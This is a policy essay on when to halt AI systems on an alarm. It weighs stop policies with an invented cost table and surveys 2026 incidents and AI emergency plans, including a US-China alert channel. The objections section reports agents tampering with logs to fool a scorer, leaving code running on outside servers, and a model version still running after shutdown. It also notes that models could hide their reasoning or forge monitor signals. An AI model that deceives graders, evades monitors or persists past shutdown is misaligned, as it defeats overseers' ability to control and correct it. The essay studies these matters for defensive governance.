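Whether to stop an AI system as soon as an alarm sounds depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, F the harm from a false stop and L the extra harm from stopping late, then stopping at once is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. If the response were a missile launch instead, F would be a nuclear war started by mistake, so p would have to be extremely high. Pausing a computer run by mistake does little harm, so a weak alarm can be enough to justify it.

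Suppose an operator gets 200 serious alarms a year, two of them real. A real incident costs $100,000 if the system stops at once, $1 million if it stops after an hour and $10 million after six hours. The operator could choose one of three policies:

- Stop at every alarm, and let a person approve the restart.
- Give staff an hour. They clear nine false alarms in ten and pause for the rest, but they also wrongly clear one real alarm in ten, which then runs for six hours.
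- Wait for proof, which takes six hours and avoids every false stop.

If a false stop costs $20,000, the first policy costs 198 × $20,000 for the false alarms plus 2 × $100,000 for the real ones, or about $4.2 million a year. The table shows the totals for the other policies and for cheaper and more expensive stops.

| Cost of one false stop | Stop at once | Check within an hour | Wait for proof |
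| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 (a test that resumes where it left off) | $0.6 million | $3.8 million | $20 million |
| $20,000 | $4.2 million | $4.2 million | $20 million |
| $200,000 (a service with many customers) | $39.8 million | $7.8 million | $20 million |

All these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact amounts. Automatic stops are clearly best for tests and training, where both of the 2026 cases began. For a busy service, a quick human check and waiting for proof are both cheaper than stopping at every alarm. Stopping at every alarm becomes cheaper than either if the worst case is bad enough. If an incident left running for six hours would cost $1 billion, stopping at once would still cost the busy service about $40 million, while the one-hour check would cost about $206 million, almost all of it from real alarms that staff wrongly cleared.

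### Objections to automatic stops

Suddenly stopping an AI system that people rely on can itself do harm, for example if a hospital uses it to schedule operations or a bank uses it to detect fraud. OpenAI's July shutdowns avoided this problem because the agents were taking internal tests and no customer service depended on them. For a working service, the automatic step could be narrower, such as removing the system's access to outside networks or its power to make changes while leaving it able to answer questions. Customers would also need a way to work without it. More broadly, Brian Jackson argues for building resilience into national strategy in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), and expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life.

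A second worry is alarm fatigue, since staff who see many false alarms may stop examining them. Automatic stops avoid this problem when pausing a system, but the people who approve restarts can still become fatigued. Someone who has approved 99 harmless restarts will probably read the hundredth file quickly. An operator could require a second reviewer for the most serious alarms and occasionally stage an incident to test whether reviewers catch it. How much extra checking staff could handle depends on the rate of false alarms, which OpenAI's report does not give for its monitors.

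The monitors may also depend on the system they watch. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the test's scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. It also found that the models described these plans very openly in their written reasoning, which is why it trusts monitors that read that reasoning. A future model might conceal its reasoning, which the Institute for Security and Technology lists as a warning sign.

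One partial answer is modeled on the line checks that NORAD sent to the other command posts. A monitor could regularly signal that it is working, and the system would stop if the signal failed, so an agent that disabled the monitor would also shut itself down. The routine signal must not share a format with the alarm, as NORAD learned in June 1980. The monitor would also have to run on machines the agents cannot reach, and the check would fail if an agent could forge the signal.

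The most serious objection is that a stop works only on copies the operator controls. Even the copies inside OpenAI took time to stop. On 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The agents had also left code running on Hugging Face's servers. A pause at OpenAI would have cut off new instructions, but Hugging Face still had to remove the code. If someone steals a model or a developer publishes it for anyone to download, the original operator cannot shut down the copies other people run.

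This objection has no good reply for models that have already escaped containment. But it strengthens the case for stopping a model early, while it is still contained, because only then can a stop be complete and cause little disruption.

### Plans for AI emergencies

Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most research on losing control of AI concerns prevention. He divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". For the second kind, he recommends investing beforehand in resilience, chiefly by limiting the systems that an AI could attack. The 2026 cases were much milder than either kind, since OpenAI regained control within days and the Medicare agent had finished its task. But a plan that relies on switching systems off is incomplete, because it doesn't cover incidents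 where regaining control is impossible.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This matters for the problem of copies because anyone who steals the weights can run the model anywhere. They also want developers to build a stronger safety culture and design systems securely from the start.

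RAND has also run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Participants play the senior officials of the National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. Chambers and colleagues recommended similar exercises for nuclear decisions.

China has begun to treat AI as a matter for its emergency services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. A year earlier, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other experts had called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies.

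International bodies could also prepare protocols to activate in a crisis without waiting for states to agree, as Chatham House suggests. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders.

Several of these plans take effect only once somebody has recognised an emergency, and that recognition was slow in both 2026 cases. METR addresses this delay more directly by proposing that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it. With a log that combined the signals from May, June and early July, OpenAI's leaders might have seen a pattern that single alerts did not reveal. METR would gain work and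 influence from such a system, but the gap in NORAD's fault records before June 1980 supports the idea.

### The US-China incident channel

An AI incident that crosses a border could look like a deliberate attack. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He kept the dispute over chip exports out of the offer. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" at their summit that week, and the White House announced it on 25 September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

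The official texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

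Neither text defines an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's would produce more alerts, mostly about minor events, but a serious incident may also look minor at first.

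Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could learn of an incident after its rival did. Even with them, the channel would have carried no warning during the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The companies worked out what had happened by comparing what each had found. A useful channel would therefore let the country responsible send a warning and let the victim ask whether an attack came from the other side's systems.

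The answer might not be honest. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and a government caught carrying out an attack could claim it was an accident. Forden raised the same problem about the proposed Moscow centre for sharing missile warnings. Technical evidence, such as logs showing what task an agent had received, would make a claim of accident easier to believe. But it might also reveal how a country's best models work, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

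Relations between the United States and China limit what the two governments can add. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

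*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that two days before that meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Both details matter more than the channel's name. In 1979, Brezhnev waited about three weeks for an answer about the NORAD alarm. OpenAI's email to Australia went unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A channel for fast incidents needs someone on duty at each end at all hours, with the authority to wake a senior official and to ask a company to stop its system while both sides examine the evidence.
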